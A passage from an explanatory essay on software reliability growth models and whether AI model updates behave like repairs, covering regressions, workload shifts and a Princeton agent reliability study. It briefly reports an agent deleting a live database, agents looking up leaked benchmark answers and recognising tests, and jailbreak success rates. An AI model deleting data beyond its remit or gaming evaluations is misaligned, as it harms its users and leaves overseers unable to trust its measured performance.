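A model can have a good u-plot and still predict badly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It might be too optimistic early on and too pessimistic later, for example. Abdel-Ghaly uses a second graph, the y-plot, to look for such changes over time. A useless method can also have a good u-plot. Miller suggested forecasting each wait from only the last one or two waits. On Musa's record this gave a gap of 0.078, smaller than either model's, although the forecasts jumped up or down whenever a wait happened to be long or short.

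Prequential likelihood exposes this trick. After each failure, one takes the probability density that the model had given to the wait that actually occurred, and multiplies these densities together:

PL = f₁(t₁) · f₂(t₂) · … · f_n(t_n),

where f_i is the forecast for wait i, made before anyone knew t_i. The number means little by itself, but the ratio between two models' scores shows which one gave more probability to what happened. Forecasts that are consistently too high or too low score badly, and so do forecasts that jump around when reliability is changing smoothly. By the 135th failure, Jelinski–Moranda was ahead of Miller's method by a factor of about six million, even though its u-plot was much worse.

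It was harder to predict which of the two serious models would forecast better. At the 95th failure, Jelinski–Moranda was ahead of Littlewood–Verrall by 6.5 to 1. Ten failures later it was behind by 11 to 1, and by the 135th failure by more than 800 to 1. The 95th failure came after 60 forecasts, so an engineer who chose Jelinski–Moranda at that point would have had the worse model for the next 40.

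Abdel-Ghaly found "no universal 'best buy'" across all the records. The models that treat all faults as equal, including Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto, predicted less accurately than the others on most records. Yet Goel–Okumoto was the best curve at Tandem. The two results are compatible because Wood forecast a year's total of new defects, while Abdel-Ghaly forecast the next failure. Still, a good record on other people's software is clearly a poor reason to trust a model. Littlewood thinks years of small changes to the models brought "only very minor benefits" in accuracy.

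### Correcting a model by its own errors

If a model is always wrong in the same way, its past errors can be used to correct it. Suppose a model has repeatedly given a 50% chance of failure within some period, and failures have come within that period 70% of the time. The next time it gives 50%, an engineer can read this as 70%. Keiller and Littlewood proposed this method, now called recalibration, in 1984. If F(t) is the model's probability of a failure by time t, and G is the curve in the u-plot of its earlier forecasts, the corrected probability is

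F*(t) = G(F(t)).

Recalibration is useful when no model is best everywhere, because it can correct a model that is wrong, provided the model's errors stay the same. On Musa's record they didn't. In the first 55 forecasts from Jelinski–Moranda, 31 failures (56%) came before the time by which the model gave a 50% chance of failure, so recalibration would have changed 50% to 56%. In the remaining 46 forecasts, 36 failures (78%) came before the model's 50% time, so the correction would have been in the right direction but far too small.

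G is also hard to use in practice. With only a few dozen past forecasts, it is an uneven step function, and using it directly adds noise to the next forecast. A new release has no past forecasts until it has started to fail. Engineers could borrow G from the previous release, but that assumes the model will be wrong about the new software in the same way as it was about the old.

### Most faults hardly ever cause a failure

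One likely reason the equal-fault models scored poorly is that real faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. The best-known evidence comes from a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM, who estimated the failure rates of individual faults in nine widely used IBM products. In each product, about a third of the faults were so rare that a single customer would meet any given one about once in 5,000 years of use. In one typical product, about 2% of the faults each caused a failure at least once every five years or so. Those faults accounted for roughly two-thirds of all failures, while the rarest third accounted for less than 1%.

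The value of removing a fault therefore depends almost entirely on which fault it is. Suppose 1,000 customers run a program continuously. Removing a fault that each customer encounters once in five years prevents 200 failures a year. Removing one that each customer encounters once in 5,000 years prevents one failure every five years. A defect count gives the two repairs equal weight, although the first prevents a thousand times as many failures.

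The second repair may not be worth making. If it has even a 1% chance of introducing a new five-year fault, it adds an average of two failures a year and prevents only 0.2. So a long run of successful repairs late in testing can leave reliability almost unchanged, or make it slightly worse, while the number of known faults keeps falling.

Testers tend to find the most active faults first, so most of the faults left at release rarely cause failures. A test of realistic length will miss them, but a large population of users will eventually encounter them. Wood noticed something similar at Tandem, where the defects customers found tended to involve conditions that were hard to reproduce in testing, such as a very large system running continuously for months.

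### What a good fit says about later failures

The National Research Council was more sceptical of growth models than Wood. Its 2015 report objects that repairs can add defects and that reliability depends on how the software is used. It also points out that many developers keep working until their software passes every automated test, which may leave no failures to fit a model to, even if the tests were poor. By the time failures in operation reveal the true failure rate, it is usually too late to correct the design cheaply. The Council preferred forecasts based on measures of the program itself, such as its complexity and how much of its code has changed recently, provided that these measures have a stable statistical relationship with failures in use.

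The Council and Wood disagree partly because the Council was judging forecasts for systems still in development, while Wood's successful forecasts came at the end of testing, when he had the full test record to fit. His early forecasts for Release 3 would have supported the Council's view.

In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) reanalysed an IBM record of 46 failures over 21 days to examine how much one can read into the shape of a fitted curve. He fitted a curve with a rising detection rate to the first 14 days, which contained 30 failures. The curve gets steeper throughout those 14 days, as if failures were becoming more frequent. When he extended it to 21 days, without refitting it or adding data, it bent at about day 14.6, after which the predicted failures become less frequent. This predicted slowdown came from the formula, which has to bend eventually.

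Other formulas gave different shapes for the same 14 days. Over the full 21 days, the failure rate never switches between rising and falling on the Goel–Okumoto curve, switches once on the delayed S-shaped curve, and switches twice on a more flexible curve. By the end of the second week, the rate is already falling on all three curves but still rising on Huynh's first curve. A manager's view of whether the software had started to improve would have depended on which formula was used.

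Huynh's curve implied about 19 failures in the last seven days, and there were 16, a difference well within ordinary Poisson variation. So a curve can give a reasonable forecast even when the data do not support its shape. But one successful forecast does not establish the shape, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts.

To test how often failure data can reveal the shape of the curve, Huynh simulated 1,000 failure histories from known curves. For each history, a statistical procedure estimated how many times the curve changed direction, and could return several possible numbers if the data were inconclusive. The hardest cases included 200 histories from delayed S-shaped curves whose bend was close to the end of the observation period. The procedure did not narrow the answer to one number for 178 of these. It did for the other 22, but 11 of those answers were wrong.

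Those were also the only wrong definite answers in all 1,000 histories. Counting them against all 1,000 gives an error rate of about 1%, which would mislead users, who act on the definite answers. Huynh cautions that the result applies to one procedure and one set of simulated cases, and that other methods might do better. Still, the difficult cases matter most for a release decision, because an engineer who wants to know whether failures have just begun to slow down is asking about a bend near the end of the data.

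Checking the fit rules out formulas that cannot reproduce the failures so far, but several incompatible formulas often remain. A series of forecasts, each later checked on the same system under unchanged conditions, is better evidence. Tandem could build up such a series during a long test of one release. It had much less evidence when the next release arrived, and the errors from reusing the earlier release's detection rate or defect total show how much can change between two versions of the same company's software.

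## Whether a new AI model counts as a repaired version of the old one

Tandem's engineers could see what had changed between two releases by comparing their code, but developers of AI models cannot do this. A new model does the same job as the old one, often under the same brand name, and its developers have tried to remove the old one's failings. But training also changes the rest of its behavior.

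### Updates as repairs

Pan and colleagues nevertheless propose treating an update as a repair, whether it retrains the model, revises the policies that govern its behaviour, or tightens the checks an action must pass before it takes effect. Engineers would log every failure along with the exposure and the versions of the model, tools and memory rules in use, and compare failure rates before and after each change.

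Restricting an agent's permissions is much like repairing a software defect. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database. If engineers withdraw an agent's permission to delete databases, and enforce this with a check that the agent cannot alter, that failure cannot recur, whatever the model outputs. The repair also stays in place when the model is replaced. Like an ordinary patch, it can have side effects, such as preventing the agent from finishing a legitimate clean-up.

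Retraining fits less well, and here the proposal is more cautious than the word "repair" suggests. Pan and colleagues make model version a covariate, which is a recorded variable whose effect a statistician estimates from the data. In its simplest form,

λ(t) = λ₀(t) · e^(βv),

where v is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The new model's failure intensity is then e^β times the old one's, and an update that made things worse gives a positive β. So nobody has to assume that the update worked.

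Suppose an agent fails 40 times in 1,000 hours of work with the old model and 30 times in 1,000 hours with the new one. The estimated ratio of the new failure rate to the old is 0.75, but if the counts follow a Poisson process, its 95% confidence limits are 0.47 and 1.20. The update may have cut the failure rate by about half or raised it by as much as 20%. If the ratio stayed at 0.75, the engineers would need nearly three times as many hours with each model to rule out an increase.

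This is a sound way to find out whether an update helped, but it cannot forecast the effect of the next one, because nobody can estimate β for a model that has not yet run. Anyone who extrapolates has to assume that the next update will resemble earlier ones, so it matters whether updates behave like the repairs in the classical models.

### Retraining leaves nothing untouched

Assumption 1 requires the system to stay the same apart from repairs. A programmer can patch a spreadsheet's display code without changing its arithmetic, but an AI model has no separate section for refunds that a programmer could correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together.

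Sometimes the old and new weights do not correspond. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B represents each piece of text internally as a list of 3,584 numbers, while its successor, Qwen3-8B, uses 4,096. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to measure how far these representations shifted in five updates of open-weight models, but could do so for only three because the lists had different lengths in the other two.

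A growth curve requires versions in order, but it can also be unclear which model succeeds which, because developers' product lines branch. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tests coding agents on a series of upgrades to the same software package. When both models ran in the same agent software, GPT-5.3-Codex, which is specialised for coding, did slightly better than the newer, general-purpose GPT-5.4.

Replacing the model can cause failures even in parts of the agent that nobody changed. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that works with different models. Adding another model from the same family required no changes to the harness, but adding one from a different family required fixing two defects in the code that reads the model's output. A fault in the harness can stay harmless for years if the old model never produces the text that triggers it. The developers therefore rerun all their tests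 after every change of model, which takes one night.

### Updates that break what worked

Assumption 2 is that repairs work and add no new faults. Researchers can check this directly by giving two versions of a model the same questions. They call a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

P(new version wrong | old version right).

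One of Sheng and Lu's examples is a school arithmetic problem. Judy teaches five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each class has 15 students, and each student pays $15. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly income, $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is what Judy would earn if she taught a total of five classes from Monday to Friday instead of five a day.

All five updates improved average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems that Sheng and Lu could use. Each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which is at least 8% of them, and more for some updates.

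These flips would be less troubling if they affected only answers that the old model had barely got right. To check this, Sheng and Lu ranked the old model's correct answers by its confidence in them and scored how well low confidence predicted a flip, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores were between 0.74 and 0.84 on multiple-choice exam questions, but between 0.44 and 0.64 on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The old model's confidence in its code was therefore a poor guide to whether the new model would also solve the problem.

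Sheng and Lu ran each model once per question, with randomness turned off. Agents normally run with some randomness, so whether they answer a question correctly can change by chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version of a model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Qwen3 scored 47.7%, 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5's 44.9%. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254.

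A change of two answers in ten was enough to count as "reliable", which is a lenient threshold. But at least half of the changed questions moved by nine answers or more, which luck cannot explain. Cacioli shuffled the labels "old" and "new" a thousand times and found that 254 losses were within the range that shuffling produced. Swapping the labels turns a loss into a gain of the same size, so the test compares the number of losses with the number of gains and does not show that the losses are noise.

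In the imperfect-debugging model, each repair removes one fault and adds r new ones. If we count each wrongly answered question as a fault, this update removed 306 faults and added 254, so r was 0.83 and losses offset about five of every six gains. This estimate comes from one pair of small models answering exam questions, so it is weak evidence about r for a leading model at work. It does show that r can be far from zero while the average score rises. The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen3 was better than its predecessor at economics, physics and psychology but worse at law, so a lawyer could not have relied on the average when deciding whether to upgrade.

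An agent's overall success rate can fall when a newer model replaces the old one. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in two coding agents and tested both agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One agent's success rate fell from 76.8% to 75.6%, a difference of six problems, which could be chance. The other's fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, or 34 problems. The researchers suggest that agents whose instructions are mixed into their program code are sensitive to small changes in a model's behaviour. *MuninAI* cites a similar result from AstaBench, a test of research agents, where a stronger model modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised ones worse.

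Replacing a smaller part has similar effects. *RAGFlip* (2026) covers question-answering systems in which a search component finds passages and a language model reads them. The researchers replaced an old keyword search with each of three newer methods and looked at cases where only the old search had found a relevant passage. In 15% to 21% of these cases, the answer went from correct to wrong. The percentage is low mainly because the language model had already answered most of these questions wrong. Of the 79 cases it had answered correctly with the old search, it got 76 wrong with the new one.

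### Harder work can hide an improvement

Assumption 3, that testing resembles use, is difficult to satisfy because a better agent changes what people use it for. Suppose an old agent does only short tasks and fails 10% of them. Its successor fails 4% of short tasks. Its users are impressed and start giving it long tasks as well, which soon make up half its work, and it fails 20% of those. Its observed failure rate is

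0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%.

A chart of failures per task shows reliability getting worse, even though the new agent is better at everything the old one did. The improvement is visible only when both agents are compared on the same tasks. The old agent was never given long tasks, so the table uses an assumed failure rate of 50% for them.

| | Only short tasks | Half short, half long |
|---|---|---|
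| Old agent | 10% | 30% |
| New agent | 4% | 12% |

Each column shows a 60% fall in the failure rate, but users move from the top left of the table to the bottom right as they give the new agent longer tasks. With these figures, the observed failure rate rises if long tasks make up more than 37.5% of the new agent's work. The observed rate can also fall without any change in the agent, if users learn which tasks it fails and stop giving it those.

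Developers can avoid the illusion by testing every generation on the same tasks, but then the tests gradually stop matching what users do. A team that kept to short tasks would correctly report that the failure rate fell from 10% to 4%, but users would see a failure rate three times as high as the team forecast. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a separate problem for safety cases.

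A better solution is to estimate the failure rate for each kind of task separately and then weight the rates by the current operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. By this definition, the new agent's reliability is 44% over 20 short tasks and 8% over 20 tasks from the mixed workload. Forecasting the next generation's reliability this way would require a failure rate for every kind of task and a forecast of what people will ask for.

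### Failures that come together, and units that change

Assumption 4 is that failures are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept it only for models that start each task in a fresh session. They exclude agents with memory, because an early mistake can affect later tasks. For example, an agent that stores the wrong delivery address may send ten parcels there, and all ten failures would have the same cause.

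Memory also carries problems from one model generation to the next. According to *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), whether stored notes remain usable depends on which model wrote them and which one reads them. A new model can therefore fail because of notes its predecessor wrote, and the log would record the failure under the new version.

Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If a thousand copies misread the same date format, the company gets a burst of failures on the day a supplier adopts that format. This clustering makes failure counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process, so the limits of 0.47 and 1.20 in the earlier example would be too narrow.

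Assumption 5, that somebody records exposure, requires more than good logs, because a new model can change what a unit of exposure means. Suppose the old agent makes 20 tool calls per task and fails 10% of tasks, while the new one makes 10 calls per task and fails 8%. Failures per task have fallen by a fifth, but failures per thousand tool calls have risen from 5 to 8 because the new agent makes fewer calls per task. A customer who pays for completed tasks would prefer the new agent, but a chart of failures per tool call would make it look worse. Measuring exposure in hours creates the same problem if the new model is faster.

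Pan and colleagues could fit failure rates for self-driving cars because the cars' mileage is on record, but they know of no public dataset of AI agent failures that also records how much the agents were used and which versions were running.

### Smooth curves without a list of bugs

So retrained models violate the classical assumptions more seriously than ordinary software does. But a better argument for growth curves works even if no one can identify specific bugs. It assumes only that there are many ways to fail, some much more frequent than others.

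Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, drew each fault's failure rate at random instead of making all the rates equal. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, the expected number of faults left after testing for time t is

N / (1 + t/B)^s,

where N is the number at the start, and B and s set the scale and shape of the distribution. For a simple case, take 100 faults with B equal to one week and s = 1. The faults' rates then average one failure a week, with many well below that and a few well above.

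| Weeks of testing | Faults left | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first nine weeks, the testers remove 90% of the faults and 99% of the failures. This fits the pattern Adams found at IBM, where a small share of faults caused most of the failures. A month without failures also lowers the estimated failure rate in Littlewood's model, though not in the Jelinski–Moranda model, because it suggests that the remaining faults are rare. A frequent fault would probably have appeared by then.

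*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, NASA report 1985, journal version 1986) allows faults to have any collection of failure rates. Miller assumed only that each fault causes failures at random at its own rate, independently of the others, and that engineers remove it after its first failure. The chance that a given fault remains then shrinks exponentially over time, but the expected number of remaining faults can follow many other curves.

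It can follow Duane's power law, for example. Imagine a program with 10 faults that each cause one failure a week, 20 that each cause one every 4 weeks, 40 that each cause one every 16 weeks, and so on. Each group is twice as large as the one before and its faults are four times rarer. Adding up the groups gives:

| Week | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a week | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

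Quadrupling the test time halves the failure rate, which is the power law with β = 0.5. The power law comes from how the number of faults increases with their rarity, not from the behaviour of any single fault. In general, if the number of faults with a rate above r is proportional to r^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, the expected total number of failures by time t is proportional to t^β.

Miller showed that the Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto, Musa–Okumoto, Littlewood and Duane–Crow curves are all special or limiting cases of a single three-parameter family, which partly answers the complaint that Duane's formula has no reason behind it. The family ranges smoothly from programs with a finite number of faults to programs with an infinite number, so a single test record may not be enough to tell which kind a program is.

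For an AI model, a "fault" in this argument could be any kind of situation that the model handles badly, such as refunds on orders paid for with two cards. Engineers would not have to identify the weights that cause it. If developers removed these weaknesses as they came up, and the weaknesses' frequencies varied widely enough, reliability would improve along a smooth curve.

### The same mathematics for repeated attempts

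Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found nearly the same mathematics in language models. Other researchers had given models many attempts at each problem in a set and noticed that the share still unsolved often fell as a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling because a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law.

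The explanation is again a mixture of exponentials. Suppose 100 problems have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected number still unsolved after k attempts is 100/(k + 1), which is 10 after 9 attempts and 1 after 99. The table for Littlewood's 100 faults has the same numbers, with weeks in place of attempts. A typical problem, with a success probability of 0.5, has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts, so nearly all the problems left are ones the model hardly ever solves.

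Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls like k^(−b) for large k if and only if the density of problems with success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many nearly impossible problems the set contains.

They checked this on Pythia, a family of small language models, with 128 mathematics problems, and on larger commercial models with 159 harmful requests. An attempt at a harmful request succeeded if it tricked the model into complying, which is called jailbreaking. Most of the models followed a power law and had the predicted surplus of requests that almost never worked. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had no surplus of such requests because attackers eventually got it to comply with every one. Its resistance fell faster than a power law.

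The jailbreaking data are close to a defect discovery curve, because each harmful request that works for the first time is a newly found weakness. Miller's appendix includes a version of his model for programs that people use in separate runs. In it, a fault remains undetected after t runs with probability (1 − p)^t, which is the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use, apart from the choice of letters.

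In Miller's model, engineers remove each fault after its first failure, but nobody changes the language model between attempts. Once attackers have found every request that works, the discovery curve goes flat, even though all of those requests still work. Suppose there are 100 requests whose probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Trying each request once gives about 50 successes, in the first round and in the hundredth, but the hundredth round adds only about 0.01 new discoveries on average. An engineer who mistook the discovery curve for reliability growth would wrongly conclude that the model had become almost perfectly safe.

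Likewise, a high pass@k shows the benefit of trying again with the same model, and contains no information about the next one.

Miller's argument applies to successive generations only if each round of training removes weaknesses roughly in order of frequency and the removed weaknesses stay removed. Developers plausibly fix common failures first, since they see more of them, but the measured regressions count against the second condition. Miller also proved that in his models, whatever the mixture of rates, the expected failure intensity can only fall, and must fall more and more slowly. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 in one of the coding agents, the failure rate on the same 500 problems rose from 22.0% to 28.8%. If faults disappeared once found, as the models assume, such a rise could only happen by chance.

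## Repeated-run tests of successive AI models

One coding agent's failure rate rose when it moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but a single upgrade isn't enough to show a growth curve. To look for one, testers have to give many models the same tasks and repeat each task often enough to tell luck from ability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this for 15 models and published the results at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They concluded that two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

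### How the Princeton study worked

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each model ran on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as searching the web and then reading a spreadsheet. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

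Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions, for a total of 955 attempts per model. The researchers then repeated the tasks with three kinds of disturbance. They had a language model reword the instructions the way hurried people type, so that one question began "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". They injected faults, such as timeouts, into a fifth of the agent's calls to outside software. They also changed the format of the data, so that 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules.

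They used this to calculate twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The last column shows the range across the 15 agents in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the Princeton University group publishes its scores.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts end the same way | 0.55–0.87 |
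| | Actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order | Whether the actions come in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether attempts take similar time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
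| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with faults, relative to success without | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same for changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Instructions | The same for reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

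The overall score is the average of three dimensions:

consistency = (outcome + average of actions and order + resources) / 3

predictability = Brier score

robustness = (faults + environment + instructions) / 3

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score highly.

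These weights are a matter of judgement. Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what most people mean by reliability, but it makes up only a ninth of the overall score, and the Brier score makes up a third. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, pointed out that the right weights depend on the application, since a bank cares more about harmful errors than about variable running costs. The reviewer also asked whether some of the twelve metrics rise and fall together, which would make the score count the same property twice.

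### Moderate gains on one benchmark, almost none on the other

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier. An airline agent on τ-bench has a short list of possible actions, so a small misreading of the request can do only limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading may lead to a completely different web search, and the error grows in later steps.

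Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs varied widely between runs of the same question. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, and so more ways to vary.

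Different settings may also have made newer generations look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in models that allowed it, which left only small variations from the hardware and software. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not offer this control, so they ran on their default settings. Many of the newer models in the study are reasoning models, while most of the older ones are not.

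Calibration improved most clearly. Early agents often claimed to be nearly certain of wrong answers, and recent ones, especially Claude models, give more realistic estimates. But on τ-bench every agent was still overconfident, and on GAIA discrimination stayed flat or got worse. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. If it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help its owner choose which results to check.

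Most agents handled faults and changed formats well. They handled reworded instructions less well, particularly on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Two corrections to the preprint

The published results replace a preprint that covered 14 models over 18 months. Princeton University reports two errors in the earlier version.

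One error was in the formula for outcome consistency. Suppose an agent succeeds on four attempts out of five. The variance of its results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The preprint instead used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a larger population and is 0.20 here. It divided this by 0.16, the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. That gives −0.25, which the code replaced with 0. Every task with mixed results scored 0 in this way, so the metric was just the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, gives this task 0.36.

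The correction made agents look more consistent. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87, although the list of models has also changed. The new figures are slightly too high because five attempts often agree by chance. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but with five attempts it scores 0.2 on average.

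The other error let agents find the answers to GAIA. Each task came with a file containing the correct answer, in a folder the agent could open. The paths of some attachments included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a well-known test. Many agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common copies. They also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

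An agent that looks up the answers will score as both accurate and consistent, but those scores won't help anyone who uses it for real work. The leaks could therefore have distorted the trend in either direction, depending on which generations of models were better at finding the leaked answers. After the fixes, the general pattern was the same, with accuracy rising much faster than the overall reliability score.

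### Has reliability separated from capability?

Outcome consistency depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that never solves a task has a consistency score of 1 on that task. If the next model solves it half the time, the score falls to 0, even though the new model is more useful.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. On one of the hardest tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all five attempts, while its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in two of five. By the Princeton formula, outcome consistency on that task fell from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they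 kept failing them.

One can allow for this by comparing an agent's inconsistency (1 minus its outcome consistency) with the maximum possible at its accuracy. For an agent with accuracy a, the maximum is 4a(1 − a), which occurs when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. The lowest-ranked agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, so its inconsistency is 0.20, or 36% of the maximum of 0.56. The figure is 20% to 29% for the four most accurate agents, whose accuracy is 75% to 80%, and 27% to 45% for the other eleven. The most accurate agents therefore seem less erratic for their level of accuracy, although this is a rough calculation from averages.

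The Brier score also depends on accuracy, but in the other direction. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Since the early agents were badly overconfident, greater accuracy would have raised their scores even if they had become no better at predicting their own failures.

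Whether the overall gain is small depends partly on how it is measured. The tracker's scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, a rise of only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the shortfall from a perfect score falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The table shows the same calculation for each part of the score.

| | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent | Fall in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 70% |
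| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 15% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 72% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 58% |

Reliability has improved almost as much as accuracy when both are measured by shortfall. Shortfall is also the more natural scale for a growth curve, because the classical models describe how failures decline. But about three-quarters of the gain in the overall score comes from predictability, the part that rises most directly with accuracy. Outcome consistency has barely changed, so the 58% offers little reassurance to a company concerned about how often its agent will confuse a customer by giving different answers on different days.

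There are two more reasons for caution. The tracker ranks agents by score, so the table compares the worst with the best, not the oldest with the newest. Its figures also appear to be averages of the two benchmarks. No whole number of successes in an agent's 130 attempts on τ-bench gives an accuracy of 79.0%, and none in its 825 attempts on GAIA gives 74.6%, yet the tracker lists both. If they are averages, the range from 0.69 to 0.87 doesn't describe either benchmark very well, because it combines a moderate improvement on airline tasks with almost none on GAIA.

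Agents with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency, and consistency has not risen automatically with accuracy so far. This evidence does not show that the two are separate in general, and the apparent gap in their progress depends heavily on the metric and scale used. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thinks trends are similar when it requires agents to succeed more often.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

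Some people argue that developers need only keep improving accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but call the argument "practically vacuous", since no current model is close to perfect on realistic work. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Agents with equal accuracy can still need different handling. If agent A fails at random and agent B always fails on the same tasks, an owner can plan around only B's failures.

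Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². At 75% accuracy the minimum is 0.25, so consistency can still vary widely. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. High enough accuracy therefore forces an agent to be consistent, but the agents in the tracker are far from that level, with none above 80%.

Rabanser and colleagues think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before it stops mattering how its failures are distributed. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month would make 100 mistakes at 99% accuracy. At 99.9% it would make ten, which might be tolerable for refunds even if they were unpredictable, but not for drug doses.

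### One upgrade, three different results

Other researchers have measured repeated success directly, using pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Three of these tests include both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507 business tasks | pass^20 | 22.0% | 46.9% |
| 17 finite element programs | pass^3 | 52.4% | 68.8% |
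| 45 audit tasks | pass^8 | 18% | 13% |

The business tasks are the ones from Li and colleagues on which Astra's results resembled agent B's. They provide the best evidence of the three, with more than 10,000 attempts per model. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model released in December 2025, which had a pass^20 of 11.75%. By the time they published their results in August 2026, about eight months later, the share of tasks that OpenAI's leading model could complete 20 times in a row had quadrupled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability barely improves.

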